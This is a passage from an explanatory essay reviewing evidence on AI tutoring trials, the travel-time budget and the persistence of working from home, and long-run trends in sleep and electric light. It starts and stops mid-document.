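| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 undergraduates | Final grades | −0.37 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle-school pupils behind in maths | Maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Google | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Maths test | +0.26 |
| *Instructor-designed AI* | Students at 19 universities | Mostly supervised written exams | +0.32 |
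| *Evaluating AI Tutoring* | 929 pupils at the start, 644 at the end | Science test | +0.33 |

The largest figure, from the Medly trial, is also the least reliable. Almost a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor than the group with it. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm set and scored the exams. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most.

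Khanmigo's effect is small partly because the average includes pupils who had left remedial maths. For pupils who took part for the whole second year, the effect is 0.14. Practice software without AI typically adds 0.05 to 0.20, and Oreopoulos and Low find that the scores can be explained without the AI tutor. Khan Academy replies that many of the comparison pupils were using other maths software, so the gain is on top of any benefit from that software. That is a fair point about the whole package, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed.

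The harmful result coincided with a drop of 0.90 standard deviations in students' use of the course website. First-generation students' grades seem to have suffered most. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other ways of studying. Only 30 lecturers took part, so differences between them could account for some of the gap in grades.

How students use AI seems to matter as much as whether they have it. In a Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in an exam without it. Pupils given a version that only offered guidance did not do worse. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let undergraduates choose how to use a chatbot while they wrote an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Those who used it as a tutor still had an advantage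 a week later, while those who let it write for them had lost theirs. Because the students chose their own approach, this difference may simply reflect how interested they were.

### Whether pupils ask for help

Most of the Tennessee pupils made little use of the AI tutor, even though it was one click away during a compulsory session. Although 96 percent tried it at least once, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically when the page loaded, but pupils wrote to it no more than before. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, has called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat.

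Younger children did even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) gave primary pupils in two American districts scheduled time with an AI reading tutor, which they were supposed to use for an hour a week. Among those working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used it, and average use was about two and five minutes a week. Having a helper sit with small groups and encourage them added one to four minutes. Reading scores did not improve.

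Pupils use educational software much more when a teacher decides that they will. In Sierra Leone, where pupils worked in pairs during ordinary lessons, 69 percent reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths tutor called Goblins, which about 6,000 Arizona pupils could use on problems that their teachers set. Half of them solved at least two problems a week and scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar classmates, though this may just be because they were keener. Only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, close to the 5 percent that researchers have come to expect of educational software.

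### Why the classroom lasted

The trials fit the idea that learning takes effort, and that most children make the effort only when a teacher and classmates expect it. David Cohen argued in *Teaching Practice* (republished in 2024) that teachers depend on their students for success. Pupils have to do the work of learning algebra themselves, whereas a surgeon can operate on a patient who is asleep. On this view, better explanations do little for a child who isn't trying to understand.

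Schools also look after children while parents work, and they award grades and certificates that colleges and employers trust, which matter even more to parents competing for college places. Software that taught fractions perfectly would provide neither childcare nor trusted credentials. Tyack and Tobin instead attribute the resistance to the school as an institution. In their account, even a technology that taught better and kept children safe would fail if it did not fit the timetable, the subjects and the teacher's routine.

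Free online courses help to separate these explanations. Adults studying at home need no supervision and aren't bound by a school timetable, yet most people who started a course gave up, which points to motivation. People who had paid were much more likely to finish, perhaps because having paid motivated them to continue, or because they wanted the certificate more.

In Peru, teachers had the laptops and often the training but hardly changed their lessons. This could reflect institutional resistance, or teachers may have seen that laptops did not make children try harder. The Sierra Leone trial counts against the idea that schools resist every new machine. Many teachers there used the chatbot for longer than the researchers had asked, and it fitted easily into an ordinary lesson with a teacher, a class and a fixed period. But the trial was an easy test, because it lasted only eight weeks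 and researchers were watching.

The helpers in the reading trials achieved very little, which counts against the idea that a friendly adult is all that motivation requires. However, the helpers in one of the two districts were middle-school pupils, and none of them taught the class or gave grades.

A better test would give the same AI course to children at home, in a supervised room with classmates, and in an ordinary class with a teacher, and would vary whether the work counted towards a grade. If the supervised room produced most of the gain, company and supervision would matter more than teaching. If children learned just as much at home but their parents still sent them to school, the parents' likelier reasons would be childcare and certificates. A test of institutional resistance would compare ordinary schools with new ones that are free to drop the timetable and year groups, with places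 assigned by lottery so that the pupils are alike.

Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that New York and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. Comparing these districts would be only a rough test of AI's effects, because they differ in many other ways. If AI works like the internet in Peru's schools, most of any benefit would also take several years to appear.

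## Commuting and working in person

Nearly all schools resumed teaching in classrooms after the closures of 2020, but offices only partly filled up again. Before 2020, going out to work had seemed as durable as going to school. Trams and cars had made the journey much faster, yet people spent about as long commuting as before, and few used the telephone or e-mail to work from home.

### An hour of travel a day

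In the 1970s Yacov Zahavi, a researcher at the World Bank, noticed that people in very different cities travelled for similar lengths of time. His work led to the travel-time budget hypothesis, which holds that people on average spend a roughly fixed time travelling each day, whatever the speed of transport. Zahavi put this time at 1.1 to 1.3 hours. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, rounded it to an hour and attributed it to instinct. In his view people are territorial animals who want to cover as much ground as they can and still get back to their "cave" at night.

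Marchetti's best example is Berlin. In 1800 the city had a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, which a person walking at 5 km/h covers in half an hour. After horse trams, electric trams, the underground and cars arrived, the radius grew to about 20 kilometres, which takes half an hour at 40 km/h. At that speed, Berliners could have stayed inside the old city and driven from its edge to the centre in under four minutes, but they spread their homes, shops and jobs over an area 64 times as large.

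Self-interest can produce the same result without any instinct. Suppose a woman can choose between a job 5 kilometres away that pays $100 a day and one 20 kilometres away that pays $115, and she values her travelling time at $10 an hour. On a bus that averages 10 km/h, the near job takes an hour of travel a day and the far one takes four. After subtracting the cost of her time, the near job is worth $90 and the far one $75, so she takes the near one. Then she gets a car that averages 40 km/h. The near job is now worth $97.50 and the far one $105, so she switches and still travels an hour a day.

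The match is exact only because of the numbers in the example. If the far job paid $105, she would keep the near one and travel for 15 minutes a day. Economic choice explains why people use part of a gain in speed to travel farther, but not why travel time would stay exactly the same.

### Stable averages, unstable parts

*Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues, 2025) reworked the data behind *The global human day* for 43 countries. People travelled for an average of 1.27 hours a day, or 1.11 hours excluding the working time of drivers, pilots and others paid to travel. As in the original study, travel time showed no clear trend with national income, but it did vary between countries, averaging 0.8 hours in Morocco and 1.8 in South Korea. Distance varies much more, from under 10 to over 150 kilometres per person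 a day in surveys of European countries and American states.

Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies and concluded that travel time is not constant, except perhaps in averages over very large groups. They suspected that researchers had picked the measures that looked stable. Zahavi counted only people who had made at least one motorised trip, because the average for everyone was not stable. Hupkes, however, found that the average for everyone was stable. Researchers who compared twelve countries in 1972 found average travel times from 39 to 90 minutes and called this a "remarkably narrow range".

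Results vary by city. In Minneapolis and St Paul, people travelled faster and further in 1990 than in 1970 but for about the same time. Commutes there became markedly longer between 1990 and 2000, according to the review *Human Mobility* (2017), while those in Washington stayed about the same length from 1968 to 1994. Total travel time rose in three of France's four largest metropolitan areas and around Osaka.

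Commuters also lose more time to traffic in bigger cities. In American data, the loss per commuter grows roughly with the city's population to the power of 0.3, so it doubles when a city is ten times as large. *Wandering in cities* (2015) concludes that the travel-time budget is wrong and that earlier researchers missed this because they averaged over large regions. This is strong evidence against a constant commute but weaker evidence against a constant total travel time, since people with long commutes may make fewer other trips. Mobile phone records fit a looser version of the hypothesis. *Exploring universal patterns in human home-work commuting from mobile phone data* (2013) found that typical commuting times hardly depended on distance within a region but differed between Portugal, Ivory Coast, Saudi Arabia and Boston.

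The hypothesis fails for individuals. In one study that Mokhtarian and Chen describe, men with full-time jobs spent about three times as long travelling as retired women. Another estimated that people whose commute became ten minutes shorter would spend about seven of those minutes at home, two on activities elsewhere, and less than half a minute on other travel. Some of them might move further out over several years, as the Berliners did, but they show no sign of aiming for a fixed amount of travel each day.

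*Seventy Minutes Plus or Minus 10* (Ahmed and Stopher, 2014) reviewed about forty years of research and reported that nobody yet knew why average daily travel times are so regular across large populations. Marchetti attributed the regularity to instinct, partly because prisoners with nowhere to go walk for an hour a day, but prison rules usually set that hour. Mokhtarian and Chen suggest that an hour or two may simply be what most people have left after sleep, work and meals.

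Americans' travel time has fallen by about a fifth since 2003, which is hard to reconcile with a strict travel-time budget. It fell partly because people worked, shopped and visited each other less. But many also no longer commuted every day, and on average they did not replace that time with other trips.

### Predictions of the end of distance

If faster transport saves little time, people might still save time by not travelling. The engineer Jack Nilles coined the word "telecommuting" in the early 1970s and proposed that office staff work at small centres near their homes. In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that people would work in an "electronic cottage", and thought office towers might stand half empty within his readers' lifetimes. In *The Death of Distance* (1997), Frances Cairncross argued that many workers would no longer need to be in a particular city to do their jobs.

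In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) argued that better communication technology can also increase the number of in-person meetings. In their model, people choose whom to deal with and whether to do so in person or electronically. Better technology lets them replace some meetings with calls, but it also lets them keep up with more people, some of whom they then want to meet. Suppose a saleswoman visits each of her 20 clients once a month. With a telephone, she can do half of her business by phone, but she can also serve 50 clients. She now makes 25 visits a month instead of 20, even though she does a smaller share of her business in person.

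Calls can therefore reduce or increase meetings, depending on how many new contacts people make. Gaspar and Glaeser judged from their data that telecommunications might increase face-to-face contact, or at least did not replace much of it. They also argued that people learn complicated ideas better by interacting than by reading.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Marchetti noted that messages and passenger travel in France had risen together since 1800, though rising incomes could explain both. The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* reported that e-mail was most common in the largest cities, even among people with similar education. This suggests that people did not use e-mail mainly to avoid living in cities, but big-city firms may simply have adopted it first.

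Distance did matter less for factories. In *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?*, Glaeser and Ponzetto describe how better communications helped companies move production to cheaper places while their leaders often stayed in the old cities. Glaeser wrote in the commentary *City Air Still Makes You Free* that people had predicted the end of cities for decades, but it had not happened.

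### Working at home before 2020

*Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025) estimates that an American's chance of working mainly from home rose from less than 1 percent in 1980 to 2.6 percent in 2019, holding job, age and schooling fixed at typical values. The personal computer, e-mail, broadband and video calls all arrived over that period.

Home workers' pay suggests that they became more productive over these decades. In 1980 they earned 44.5 percent less an hour than similar people in offices, and by 2022 they earned 6.5 percent more. Part of that gain came from changes in who worked at home, but the pay penalty for working at home also shrank in a survey that followed the same people over time, from 18.5 percent in 2000 to 3.1 percent in 2022.

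Firms with the same tools also made different choices about working from home. Around 2010, all of JetBlue's call-centre staff worked at home, American Airlines allowed none of its call-centre staff to, and United had some at home and some in the office. JetBlue's staff had to visit the office only once a month, so they could live up to three hours' drive away. For those who lived that far away, the monthly round trip averaged about 17 minutes per working day.

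The best evidence from before the pandemic comes from Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency with 16,000 employees. Its managers wanted to save on rent and keep their staff longer, but they worried that people would slack off at home, and no other Chinese call centre had tried home working. Bloom, Liang and colleagues helped them run a trial, reported in *Does Working from Home Work?* (2013). The company asked 996 call-centre employees in Shanghai whether they wanted to work at home four days a week, and 503 were interested. Of these, 249 had a private room, broadband and at least six months' experience. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked at home on this schedule for nine months, and the others stayed in the office.

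The home workers got 13 percent more done. About nine points of this came from taking fewer breaks and sick days, and four from handling more calls a minute, which they attributed to the quiet. They were half as likely to quit as the office workers, and the firm estimated that it saved about $2,000 a year on each of them. But they were only about half as likely to be promoted as office workers who performed equally well.

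After the trial, Ctrip let everyone choose where to work, and more than half of the participants changed their minds. Everyone in the office group had volunteered to work at home, but two thirds now decided to stay in the office because they feared loneliness and missing promotion. Half of the home group went back to the office, mostly those who had done badly at home. With people sorted this way, the gain from home working rose to 22 percent.

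The trial shows that home working could be profitable years before most firms tried it, and that neither managers nor staff could predict whom it would suit. It shows less about other office jobs, because the call-centre staff worked independently and the computer system counted every call. One of the researchers, James Liang, was also Ctrip's co-founder and chairman, although random assignment limits how much that could have affected the result. Monte and colleagues report that productivity fell by 8 to 19 percent at an Indian technology company, where skilled staff worked in groups, when everyone began working from home in the pandemic.

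### Paid days at home since 2020

According to the think tank AEI, the share of paid working days that Americans spent at home rose from 4.7 percent in 2019 to 61.5 percent in May 2020. In April 2021, Barrero, Bloom and Davis used surveys of more than 30,000 people to predict, in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, that the share would settle at 20 percent. Home working did last, at a slightly higher level than they predicted. In *SWAA September 2026 Updates*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) put the share at about 26 percent in July 2026. They calculate that the pandemic increased home working by as much as almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace.

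Their monthly figures move around by two or three points. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they ranged from 24.5 to 27.3 percent, as FRED's *Work from Home Rate* (2026) shows. The yearly averages by education are more informative. They give the percentage of full paid days that people worked at home, and the last column covers only part of the year:

| Education | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
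|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 31.4 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| 1 to 3 years of college | 39.0 | 30.1 | 25.9 | 23.9 | 23.1 |
| Four-year degree | 54.5 | 40.0 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Graduate degree | 59.0 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 34.5 | 32.7 |

Barrero and colleagues describe these rates as stabilising since about 2023. The rate has stabilised for people with only a high-school education, but it has fallen by four points since then for people with a four-year degree.

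The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figure of 35 percent is higher because it includes anyone who did some of their work at home, such as a teacher marking essays in the evening, while Barrero and colleagues count only days with at least six hours of work.

Barrero and colleagues' national figure of 26 percent is probably somewhat too high. The Bureau found that 19 percent of workers with a high-school diploma and no college did any work at home on a working day. Barrero and colleagues find that people with this much schooling or less spend 19 to 21 percent of their full days at home, which should be a smaller number. Their survey is online, and they warn that it may include too many people who are comfortable with technology, especially among the least educated. An error of this kind could not produce the jump in 2020, however.

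Most people still go out to work. In the year to August 2026, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent split the week between on-site and remote work, and 12 percent were fully remote. Remote work has grown unevenly across countries. Davis (2025), in *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements*, reports the highest rates in English-speaking countries and the lowest in Asia. Much the same software is available in all these places, so the gap must have other causes, such as the size of people's homes, the kinds of jobs they do or what their managers expect.

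### A model of the jump

Going to the office is partly a social norm, which people follow partly because others do. Someone who stays at home while everyone else goes in misses conversations and may look lazy. If most colleagues also stay at home, that person misses less and is unlikely to look lazy.

Suppose that staying at home for a day costs a worker $40 in missed contact and lost reputation if all her colleagues are in the office, and that this cost shrinks in proportion as more of them stay at home. Her net gain from a day at home is then

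*s* − 40(1 − *x*),

where *s* is what she saves in travel and trouble and *x* is the share of her colleagues at home. If *s* is $20, she gains once *x* is more than one half. When 5 percent are at home she loses $18 by joining them, and when 60 percent are at home she gains $4.

If all workers were like her, everyone would end up in the office or everyone at home. Real workers differ, so imagine a firm of 100 people in three groups:

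| Group | People | Saving from a day at home (*s*) | Net gain if 10% are at home | Net gain if 70% are at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long commute | 10 | $45 | +$9 | +$33 |
| Ordinary commute | 60 | $20 | −$16 | +$8 |
| Lonely at home | 30 | −$5 | −$41 | −$17 |

At first only the ten with very long commutes stay at home. If the firm lets twenty ordinary commuters try it, 30 percent are at home and each of the twenty loses $8 a day, so they all gradually return to the office. Then a pandemic closes the office. When it reopens, the thirty lonely people return at once, but 70 percent are still at home, so the ordinary commuters stay there. The share at home has risen from 10 percent to 70 without any change in tastes or technology.

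In another firm, sixty people might be lonely at home and only thirty have an ordinary commute. When its office reopens, 40 percent are at home. The ordinary commuters lose $4 a day by staying there, so they return, and the share at home falls back to 10 percent. The same shock can therefore change how many people work from home permanently in one firm and only temporarily in another.

Monte and colleagues found this pattern among American cities. They built a much fuller version of the model, in which people work better downtown when others are there too, and compared it with mobile-phone records up to mid-2022. In cities with more than 1.5 million workers, trips to the centre fell by 80 percent and then settled at about 60 percent of their old level. In the smallest cities, trips fell about as far but recovered completely. House prices differed in a similar way. In New York and San Francisco,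 homes near the centre lost some of their extra value and had not regained it, whereas in Madison, Wisconsin, the old pattern returned.

### Coordination or learning

The simple model leaves out managers, who can solve the coordination problem within a firm by telling everyone to work at home on Fridays, or all week, as JetBlue did. If home working was so profitable, managers could have ordered it before the pandemic. A coordination problem is more convincing between firms, because no single employer can decide whether a whole business district is worth travelling to.

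Another explanation is that managers did not know home working would be worthwhile. In the revised version of their paper, Barrero and colleagues estimate that what firms and workers learned from being forced to experiment can account for over 90 percent of the lasting rise in home working. The Ctrip trial supports this explanation, since managers were unsure about home working until they ran the trial, and half the participants had misjudged what would suit them. The trial is also evidence against the coordination model as a general explanation, because home working succeeded while most of the staff were still in the office. However, Ctrip's staff hardly depended on one another, so they had little to coordinate.

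The recovery of the small cities fits the coordination model better, since their workers also had the chance to learn. This evidence is not decisive, because those workers may have learned that the office suited them. Small cities have shorter commutes and fewer jobs that people can do from home.

The two explanations imply opposite conclusions about whether the shift to home working left people better off. In the coordination model, each person who stays at home makes the office less useful to others but does not take that loss into account. Monte and colleagues estimate that the cities that moved to more home working are 2.3 percent worse off on average, even after counting the time saved on commuting. Barrero and colleagues estimate that returning to the earlier working arrangements would make workers 2.6 percent worse off. Both figures come from models rather than direct measurement,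 and they depend heavily on how much people gain from being near each other.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the partial return to offices. People who have worked from home want about half a day more of it per week than they get, and actual practice has stayed close to employers' plans since mid-2022, so workers don't have the free choice they have in the model. In the model, each person also works either entirely at home or entirely at the office, but twice as many full-time employees split the week as work entirely at home. A better model would treat each day separately, because two or three days together in the office may be enough for most important meetings, and a fourth may not be worth the commute.

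The slow fall in home working among graduates may help to distinguish between the explanations. If coordination matters most, the fall could suddenly speed up in some firms once too few people work from home for it to remain acceptable. If people mainly learned what suits them, the fall should level off.

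## Sleep

Sleep takes up more of the day than any other activity. American time diaries show that people slept 28 minutes a day more in 2025 than in 2003. Doctors and journalists nonetheless often write that electric light, television and now phones have cut sleep by one or two hours a night. The diaries begin long after the light bulb, so evidence for a loss that large has to come from older figures.

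### Where the lost hours come from

In 1993 a national commission on sleep disorders reported, without citing a source, that Americans had reduced their sleep by more than 20 percent over the past century. Lauderdale, in *Are Americans sleeping less then they used to?*, traced the figures that other researchers do cite.

The oldest comparisons of sleep length are about children. For a survey published in 1913, teachers in six small western cities told pupils to look at the clock when they went to bed and when they woke. Those aged 9 to 12 slept about 10 hours. In a 1964 master's thesis, 113 children of the same age said they usually slept 9.3 hours, about 40 minutes less. A standard textbook of sleep medicine gives the two averages as 10.5 and 9.2 hours, which makes the drop nearly 80 minutes.

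Even 40 minutes may overstate the drop, because the first group recorded clock times and the second group estimated how long they slept. A 2002 survey used both methods on the same American 10- to 19-year-olds. Their diaries gave 9.2 hours and their estimates 8.0, so the change of method alone could produce a bigger drop than the sources show.

Webb and Agnew probably used the same two sources in *Are we chronically sleep deprived?* (1975), which reported that students in 1910–11 had slept an hour and a half longer than a group in 1963. Time magazine reported that Webb had found this loss among Americans in general. The same difference still appears in *Sleep and Cardio-Metabolic Disease*, a medical review that gives an American average of 9 hours for 1910 and 7.5 for 2014.

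Comparisons of adult sleep over time usually start in 1960, when the American Cancer Society asked about a million people how long they slept. Its volunteers had recruited friends, relatives and neighbours, who were much better educated than the national population. Lauderdale puts the respondents' age-adjusted average at about 7.7 hours. In 2015, The New Yorker gave a figure of 8.5 hours for that period.

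The best long comparison uses the times people said they went to bed and got up on weekdays. The gap between them was 8.2 hours in 1942, 7.3 in 1990 and 7.7 in 2013, so Lauderdale thinks adults may have lost half an hour. Gallup's *In U.S., 40% Get Less Than Recommended Amount of Sleep* reports a loss of more than an hour since 1942, but it compares people's own estimates of how long they sleep. Both comparisons start after most American homes had electric light.

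### Communities without electric light

Some researchers have instead gone to places that still have no electricity. In *Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies* (2015), Yetish, Kaplan and colleagues studied the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who live mainly by hunting, gathering and, in Bolivia, small-scale farming. Participants wore wrist monitors, which infer sleep from a lack of movement, for 6 to 28 days.

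Yetish and colleagues used wrist monitors to measure sleep in three preindustrial societies, the Hadza of Tanzania, the San of Namibia and the Tsimane of Bolivia. People slept for 5.7 to 7.1 hours a night, with 6.9 to 8.5 hours between first falling asleep and finally waking. On average they fell asleep 3.3 hours after sunset, with at most a small fire for light, and they usually woke before dawn. Among the San, the monitors recorded possible naps on no more than 7 percent of winter days and 22 percent of summer days. Yetish and colleagues concluded that people in industrial societies do not sleep less than was normal for most of human history.

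That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since three tropical groups living today may not sleep as people did elsewhere or in the past. The study also had no comparison group with electric light. *Access to Electric Light Is Associated with Shorter Sleep Duration* (de la Iglesia, Fernández-Duque and colleagues, 2015) compared two Toba/Qom communities in northern Argentina, one with free access to electricity and one with none. People in both wore wrist monitors for a week in summer and a week in winter. Those with electricity slept 56 minutes less in winter and 43 minutes less in summer, though the summer difference could be due to chance. They went to bed later but got up at about the same time.

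The two communities share a language and a history, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing the Hadza with Americans. They separated in the early 1990s, when one group moved 50 kilometres away to the edge of a town (Weintraub, 2015, *Electric Light Means Later Bedtimes*). But the comparison covers only two places, and something about town life other than lamps could have kept people up.

Other comparisons are more consistent about when people sleep than about how long. *Sleep patterns in Amazon rubber tappers with and without electric light* reports that, among 340 tappers, those with electric light went to bed 40 minutes later on workdays and said they slept half an hour less. In Mozambique, *Comparison between an African town and a neighbouring village* found later sleep in the town but not shorter sleep. The body's clock seems to shift too. *Access to electric light is associated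 with delays*, by Casiraghi, Plano and colleagues, found that Toba/Qom people with electric light began to release melatonin, a hormone that prepares the body for sleep, later in the evening.

Yetish's results and de la Iglesia's can both be right. The Hadza may sleep less than Americans because of heat, noise or hard ground, and might sleep even less if they had lamps.

### Industrial and non-industrial societies

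De la Iglesia told the University of Washington that the loss was probably larger in highly industrialised societies. Samson and McKinnon (2025) found the reverse in *Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment?*, which combined 54 studies of 5,101 people whose sleep was measured with wrist monitors or electrodes recording brain activity. People in industrial societies slept 7.1 hours on average, and those in non-industrial societies slept 6.4. Adjusted for age and sex, the gap was 45 minutes, with a plausible range of 5 minutes to almost an hour and a half.

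Only ten of the groups were non-industrial, and just three of those were foragers. Samson and McKinnon also left out people with diagnosed sleep disorders. Fewer people get a diagnosis where there are few doctors, so this exclusion probably removed more of the bad sleepers from the industrial samples.

The larger difference was in the share of time in bed that people spent asleep, which was 88 percent in industrial societies and 74 percent elsewhere. Dividing hours asleep by these shares gives about 8.1 hours in bed for industrial societies and 8.7 for the others. The non-industrial groups therefore slept about 40 minutes less but probably spent half an hour more in bed. A survey that recorded only bedtimes and rising times would have made them appear to sleep longer.

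Samson and McKinnon attribute longer sleep in industrial societies to safer and more comfortable places to sleep. If they are right, technology has delayed sleep but also lengthened it, through solid walls and heating. They also found that industrial groups had a weaker daily cycle of rest and activity. These groups scored 0.63, compared with 0.70 for non-industrial groups, on an index from 0 to 1 of how regular, unbroken and pronounced the cycle is. Daylight and the night's cold help to set the body's clock, and people who live indoors are less exposed to both.

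### Fifty years of measurements

*Has adult sleep duration declined over the last 50+ years?* (Youngstedt, Goff and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 168 studies published between 1960 and 2013, in which 6,052 healthy adults slept with electrodes or wrist monitors, and found no trend over time. The same data clearly showed that old people sleep about an hour less than young adults, so a general loss of one or two hours should have been visible.

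Lauderdale objects that most of these studies had fewer than 20 people and that researchers deliberately chose normal sleepers for all of them. Webb and Agnew's 1975 experiment, for example, included only young men who said they slept seven to eight hours. If researchers in every decade choose people who sleep about that long, the average will stay about the same even if everyone else's sleep changes.

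Time diaries, which cover the whole population, also show no lasting decline. American adults recorded 8 hours 29 minutes of sleep a day in 1975, 8 hours 4 minutes in 1985 and 8 hours 29 minutes again in 2003. In Britain the average rose from 7 hours 23 minutes in 1974 to 8 hours 6 minutes in 2015, according to *Sleep differences in the UK between 1974 and 2015*.

Some other records show small losses. Finnish men reported sleeping 7.57 hours in 1975 and 7.39 in 2011 (Hublin, Haasio and Kaprio, 2020, *Changes in self-reported sleep duration with age*). *Trends in Nurses' Sleep* combined 103 studies and found that nurses' sleep fell by 29 minutes between 1985 and 2022. The loss had reached 12 minutes in the 2010s and more than doubled in the pandemic years.

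Changes in the population are too small to explain much of the American gain in sleep since 2003, though USAFacts' *Are Americans sleeping more or less?* (2026) suggests that they are partly responsible. Full-time workers sleep 44 minutes less than people outside the workforce, but the latter's share grew by only four percentage points, which adds less than two minutes to the average. The fall in the share of households with children adds about one more minute, and ageing adds less than that. MDedge's *Americans are getting more sleep* reports that the weekday gain came mostly from earlier bedtimes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens are keeping Americans as a whole up later.

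The survey's nine hours are not nine hours of sleep, however. They include naps and time spent lying awake, so part of the gain could be insomnia. Live Science's *Americans Sleep Less than They Think They Do* describes a study by Lauderdale in which 669 middle-aged adults wore monitors. They spent 7.5 hours a night in bed and slept for 6.1. The table shows how much the answer depends on the method:

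| People | What researchers counted | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, work nights, 2013 | Their own estimate of sleep | 6.8 | Lauderdale |
| The same adults | Bedtime to getting up | 7.7 | Lauderdale |
| Americans aged 15 and over, 2025 | Diary, with naps and sleeplessness | 9.0 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 669 middle-aged Americans | Monitor, time in bed | 7.5 | Live Science |
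| The same adults | Monitor, time asleep | 6.1 | Live Science |
| Hadza, San and Tsimane | Monitor, first sleep to final waking | 6.9–8.5 | Yetish and colleagues |
| The same groups | Monitor, time asleep | 5.7–7.1 | Yetish and colleagues |

When measured with the same kind of monitor, middle-aged Americans' sleep falls within the range of the three groups without electricity. The Americans' nine hours and the Hadza's six were measured differently, so the gap between them does not show that modern life has added three hours of sleep.

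### Sleep in two parts

Artificial light may have changed the pattern of sleep more than its duration. The historian Roger Ekirch argued in *At Day's Close* that before the industrial age, Western Europeans slept in two parts, with an hour or so of quiet wakefulness in between. Some readers took this to mean that unbroken sleep is a modern invention and that waking in the middle of the night is natural.

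Yetish and colleagues found no long waking periods in the middle of the night in any of their three groups. They suggest that two-part sleep, if it was common, was a response to the long winter nights of northern Europe. On this view, electric light and heating made European evenings more like tropical ones, which restored the single period of sleep that humans had before they moved north.

This explanation is neat, but wrist monitors are a poor way to test it. They register movement, so they can easily count someone lying still and awake as asleep, and Ekirch described this kind of quiet wakefulness. *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* calls for better methods for this reason, and adds that little is known about sleep in non-industrial groups at high latitudes, where the explanation would have to hold. Ekirch's evidence is also limited, because old texts that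 mention a "first sleep" show that people knew the habit but not how many people had it or how often.

Even if Ekirch is right about two-part sleep, its end may not have reduced how long people slept. He told Youngstedt's team that each part lasted three to four hours, and they infer that the total was probably no more than seven hours.

### Broadband in Germany

Most studies of screens show only that people who use them late at night sleep less, which may be because bad sleepers reach for their phones. *Broadband Internet, Digital Temptations, and Sleep* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2017) addresses this problem by using two features of Germany's telephone network to predict who had a fast connection. Broadband ran over telephone lines and became much more expensive for homes more than 4.2 kilometres from the local exchange. Parts of East Germany had also installed an advanced telephone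 network in the early 1990s that turned out not to work with broadband. Neither feature should otherwise have much effect on how people sleep.

They applied this to 24,680 people aged 18 to 59 who answered a national survey between 2008 and 2012. Broadband reduced sleep on workdays by 25 minutes, and by 70 minutes among people aged 30 or younger. It had no clear effect at weekends, when people who stayed up late could sleep in.

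The margin of error on the 25-minute estimate runs from almost zero to about 50 minutes. People living far from a telephone exchange may also have differed in other ways, such as having to leave earlier for work, although the result held when people were compared within smaller regions. The survey asked for sleep in whole hours, and its workday average was 6.8 hours, compared with 7.8 in German diaries from about the same time. The effect did not appear at weekends, which suggests that broadband users did not merely feel that they slept less.

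About 80 percent of the sample had broadband. If everyone who had it lost 25 minutes, the average German would have slept 20 minutes less on workdays. Earlier bedtimes among other people, or shorter working hours, could easily offset a loss of that size in a national average.

### Biology and the alarm clock

The stability is partly biological, because people who miss sleep make some of it up. Webb and Agnew had 16 men sleep in a laboratory from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. for three nights, and on the fourth night let them sleep until they woke. All of them slept longer, by two hours on average. Webb and Agnew took this as a sign that modern people are short of sleep, but admitted that the men might have overslept, just as people overeat when food is unlimited.

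The body's needs alone cannot explain why average sleep in rich countries changed so little, since the averages for non-industrial groups in Samson and McKinnon's data range from 5.3 to 7.9 hours. Work and school schedules probably explain some of it, because they fix when people get up. On average, Americans went to bed at 10:20 on weekdays in 1942, at 11:00 in 1990 and at 10:45 in 2013, while their rising time stayed between 6:20 and 6:40. People who must get up at 6:30 can't go to bed much later for long before they are too tired to continue.

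Electric light seems to have delayed bedtimes by about half an hour to an hour where researchers could compare similar communities. Total sleep in rich countries has changed by less than that in most records since the 1940s, perhaps because better bedrooms offset some of the sleep lost to later evenings. Nobody has measured both effects in the same place.

Yearly averages also hide a change in how sleep varies with the seasons. The San and the Tsimane slept nearly an hour longer in winter than in summer. In Berlin, where winter nights are almost nine hours longer than summer nights, a study that Yetish and colleagues cite found a difference of only 18 minutes.

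USAFacts notes that American sleep rose especially fast after 2019, just as many people stopped commuting. If people working from home gained their extra sleep by getting up later, work schedules had been limiting sleep more than electric light or phones had. But if they also stayed up later, evening activities matter more than the time they have to get up.

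## Friendship and finding a partner

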